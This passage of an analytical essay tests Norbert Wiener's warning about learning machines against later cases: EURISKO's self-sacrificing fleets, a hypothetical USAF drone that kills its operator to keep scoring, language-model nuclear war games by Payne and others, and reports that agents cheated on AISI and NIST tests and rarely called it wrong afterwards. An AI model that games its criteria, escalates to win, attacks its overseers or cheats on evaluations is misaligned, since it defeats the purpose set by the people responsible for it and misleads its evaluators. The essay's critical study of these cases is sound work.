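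Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener was still fairly relaxed about computers. Samuel wrote that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified because computers had done so much for human progress.

This is a fair point about automation in general, but the comments do not mention nuclear weapons, and the benefits of computers elsewhere do not show whether Wiener's warning about those weapons was right. Samuel also observed that Wiener had not foreseen in 1952 how fast and complex computers would become. If Wiener was right that a machine's skill makes a bad rule more dangerous, this progress was a reason for more concern.

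### Would a state let a machine decide?

Wiener only conjectured that states would use learning machines in this way, and this is the weakest premise in his argument. The closest known case is Perimeter, a Soviet system that went on duty in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. A small crew in a deep bunker was to fire command rockets if the leadership had given permission in advance, contact with it had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. The rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below. The Soviet Union considered a version without the crew but rejected it.

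Perimeter followed fixed conditions and did not learn, so it is more like the simpler automatic devices that Wiener supposed were already in use. But it suggests a motive he said little about. The Soviet leaders were afraid they would be dead before they could give the order, and did not think a machine would judge better than they could.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define control or provide any way to verify that people kept it. Still, as of December 2026, no nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have given a learning machine the power to launch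 nuclear weapons.

Wiener's machine could do harm even without the power to decide on an attack. The 2024 statement covers the decision itself but not the predictions behind it. A president with a few minutes to decide and a computer's estimate that 60% of the country would survive is fully in control but may still order the attack.

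## What machines that play war games have done

Wiener had no war-gaming machine to examine, but people have since built several. To compare one with his example, we need to know what criterion of victory it had, whether it met that criterion in a way that undermined the purpose behind it, and whether the result had real consequences.

### EURISKO's fleets

Traveller is a science-fiction role-playing game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each entrant spent an imaginary trillion credits on warships and fought the other entrants under published rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered in 1981 with help from his program EURISKO, which designed fleets and compared them in simulated battles against each other.

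The other contestants laughed at EURISKO's fleet and then lost to it in every round, according to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, as quoted in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*. Lenat said that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played. EURISKO was quite close to Wiener's machine because it practised on simulated battles, had a fixed criterion, and reached a policy that experienced players thought absurd.

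The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat entered and won again. By some reports, his fleet destroyed its own damaged ships, because one slow ship would have made the whole fleet less agile. The rules rewarded agility and set no value on the crews, who would die if an admiral did this in a real war.

Only the tournament title was at stake, and Lenat only wanted to win it, so for him the victory was real rather than nominal. The organisers had more reason to complain, and they reportedly asked him to stay away the following year. Players have also pointed out that a fleet had to survive only its current battle, whereas a navy on campaign must be able to fight again.

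The evidence for the self-destroying ships is not very good. In *Note to Self* (2025), a war-gaming blogger wrote that the EURISKO story was "drifting into the legend and folklore territory". Some retellings describe the 1981 ships as agile, while others say the fast fleet came a year later. A Traveller player who posts as petedavies gathered the 1981 fleet list, Lenat's academic paper and two later articles, but still could not find much of what he wanted to know.

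### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points by destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. By Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator because refusals kept it from scoring. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

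After newspapers around the world repeated the story, Hamilton said he had misspoken. It was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

The drone story is Wiener's example with a smaller weapon. It includes a failed repair, in which the trainers rule out one bad policy and the machine adopts another. But a person made up the ending, so the story is not evidence that machines behave this way. A real simulation would have needed an operator and a tower that the drone could attack. A learning machine can discover only the moves its designers have made possible, and designers who allowed these attacks would probably have had the danger in mind already.

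### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the fullest record of machines playing at nuclear war. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used three large language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

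The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, but he showed the models only verbal descriptions.

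On each turn, the side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the difference. A side won outright if its territorial lead reached 5 points. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

Payne also discounted threats against cities, so a strategic threat worth 850 points counted as only 350 until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. An all-out conventional war was worth 100 points, so a player making the strategic threat had a lead of 250 points over an opponent fighting such a war before first use, and 750 afterwards. The discount made using a small nuclear weapon more valuable to any player who planned to threaten a large attack.

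Fighting wore down both sides' forces, and an all-out nuclear exchange could destroy 70% of conventional forces in one turn, but no victory condition covered those forces or civilian deaths. If both sides launched all-out attacks in the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction, but a side that launched alone gained territory. The victory conditions therefore did not include a survival condition of the kind Wiener asked for.

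Payne gave the models no single overall objective. He assumed that they would seek their state's security, perhaps with territory or power as a proxy, and acknowledged that the code did not make this explicit. He described the individual crises more directly. In a race for mineral deposits, he told the models that whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. In another crisis, he told them that failing to strike first meant certain destruction and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

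In one mineral race, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a tactical nuclear strike (one against a military target on the battlefield) and won. This looks very much like a nominal victory, but the game ended on that turn, so nobody can say what the minerals would have been worth to a country that had just started a nuclear war.

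In a different crisis, Payne told the players that defeat would end their nation's independence. GPT-5.2 nevertheless described territory as "the only victory metric", and Payne did score the game by territory alone.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached tactical use | Reached strategic threats | Reached strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
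| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Claude won 67% of its games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini won 33%. The other percentages also include games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne used different crises for the games with and without deadlines, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the crises.

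No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the enemy, which Payne found puzzling and somewhat alarming. The scoring makes this less puzzling, because a concession could only lose territory and earned no credit for the lives it might save.

### What the 95% counts

Reports of the study disagree about what its best-known figure, 95%, measures. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, applies it to tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* takes it to mean that a tactical weapon went off in 20 of the 21 games. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the nuclear and war-gaming specialists Panda and Reddie (2026) also give 95% as the share of games in which at least one side made nuclear signals.

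Payne's paper reports the figure 95% for two separate results. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95% of games, and at least one side did so in every game. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Strategic threats, against cities, occurred in 76%.

The figure for tactical use is probably an upper limit. Payne counted every action numbered 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that are threats and don't require firing anything. The figure is also a share of games rather than decisions. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical essay on the study, actions numbered 450 or above made up no more than 11% of any model's actions.

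Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that Payne added to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a player chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities.

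*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that these accidents could only make matters worse, and that they affected 18 of the 21 games. Payne reported all this, but he also cited GPT-5.2 as a model that had "proved willing" to reach the top of the scale, which his own data do not support.

### Where the escalation came from

Wiener's machine would have learned its policy from the results of war games. Payne's models had finished their training before they played, and winning or losing did not change them, though they could remember an opponent's earlier moves within a game. If they pursued territory, it was because of something in Payne's instructions, the crisis he described or the text they had learned from.

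The models also gave up territory in a way that Wiener's machine would not. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against other models, and often gave avoiding a nuclear spiral as its reason. Claude threatened cities in most of its games but never attacked them. A machine trained on Payne's scores would have lost this restraint wherever it lowered the score.

Payne suspected that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. An earlier war-game study, summarised by Stanford HAI, fits this idea. All five of its models escalated, some as far as nuclear use. The most escalatory was the only one without such training, though a single model is weak evidence.

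The most detailed criticism came from Panda and Reddie, who argued that it is a category error to treat games between language models as ordinary war games. Ordinary war games are meant to study how people make decisions under pressure, while games between models provide data about models. This is a good objection to using Payne's results to predict what presidents would do, but it does little to weaken a comparison with Wiener, who was asking about the machine.

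Panda and Reddie also suggested that the models escalated because they had learned from a distorted public record. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 had learned from the same text whether it stayed passive or launched.

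In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, replied with a small experiment. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let the players set their own aims. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

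This result is the most like Wiener's warning, since the disaster followed a change to a goal that mentioned only winning the dispute. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so the experiment can't show why the two studies differ. League and Dawson proposed running a single model a few hundred times, varying the goal and the form of the moves separately.

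Two larger studies from August 2026 support the same conclusion. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that their leadership expected them to "WIN" and that a nuclear launch would win immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the language and the situation, even when it was so far ahead that it would have won without launching.

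Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, single questions about crises and gave them no score to win by. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

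GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and behaved very differently in them, but the studies differed in more than the goal. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, partly because some models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. He also ruled out retaliation. Jensen and colleagues used real countries and left the consequences open.

Touchent's other results also show that the criterion does not determine what a language model will do. With its side already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese, under the same rules. The language of the instructions would make no difference to a machine like Wiener's, which chooses moves only by their effect on the score. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when it was losing.

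Nothing real was at stake in any of these games. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already help to advise human strategists. Officers have also begun to play against them. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. NSI designed the instructions to make the model weigh its objectives against the risk of escalation, which partly answers Wiener's complaint about war games that reward only winning.

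### Passing the test and missing its purpose

Tests unrelated to war provide better evidence that current models will meet a criterion at the expense of its purpose. Developers test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, to find out what they can do. An agent that finds the answer instead of working it out gets full marks and gives the developers a false idea of its ability. NIST, the US standards agency, has documented agents that solved test problems with information they would not have had in a realistic setting.

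The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models cheated in cybersecurity tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It did not prompt any model to cheat, and it regards its figures as minimums because its automatic monitor may miss cases. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

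Wiener's machine wins by following faulty rules, whereas an agent that cheats may break a rule that its testers wrote down but the scoring does not enforce. Stating the purpose more fully would have helped Wiener's machine, but it may not help with an agent that ignores clear instructions.
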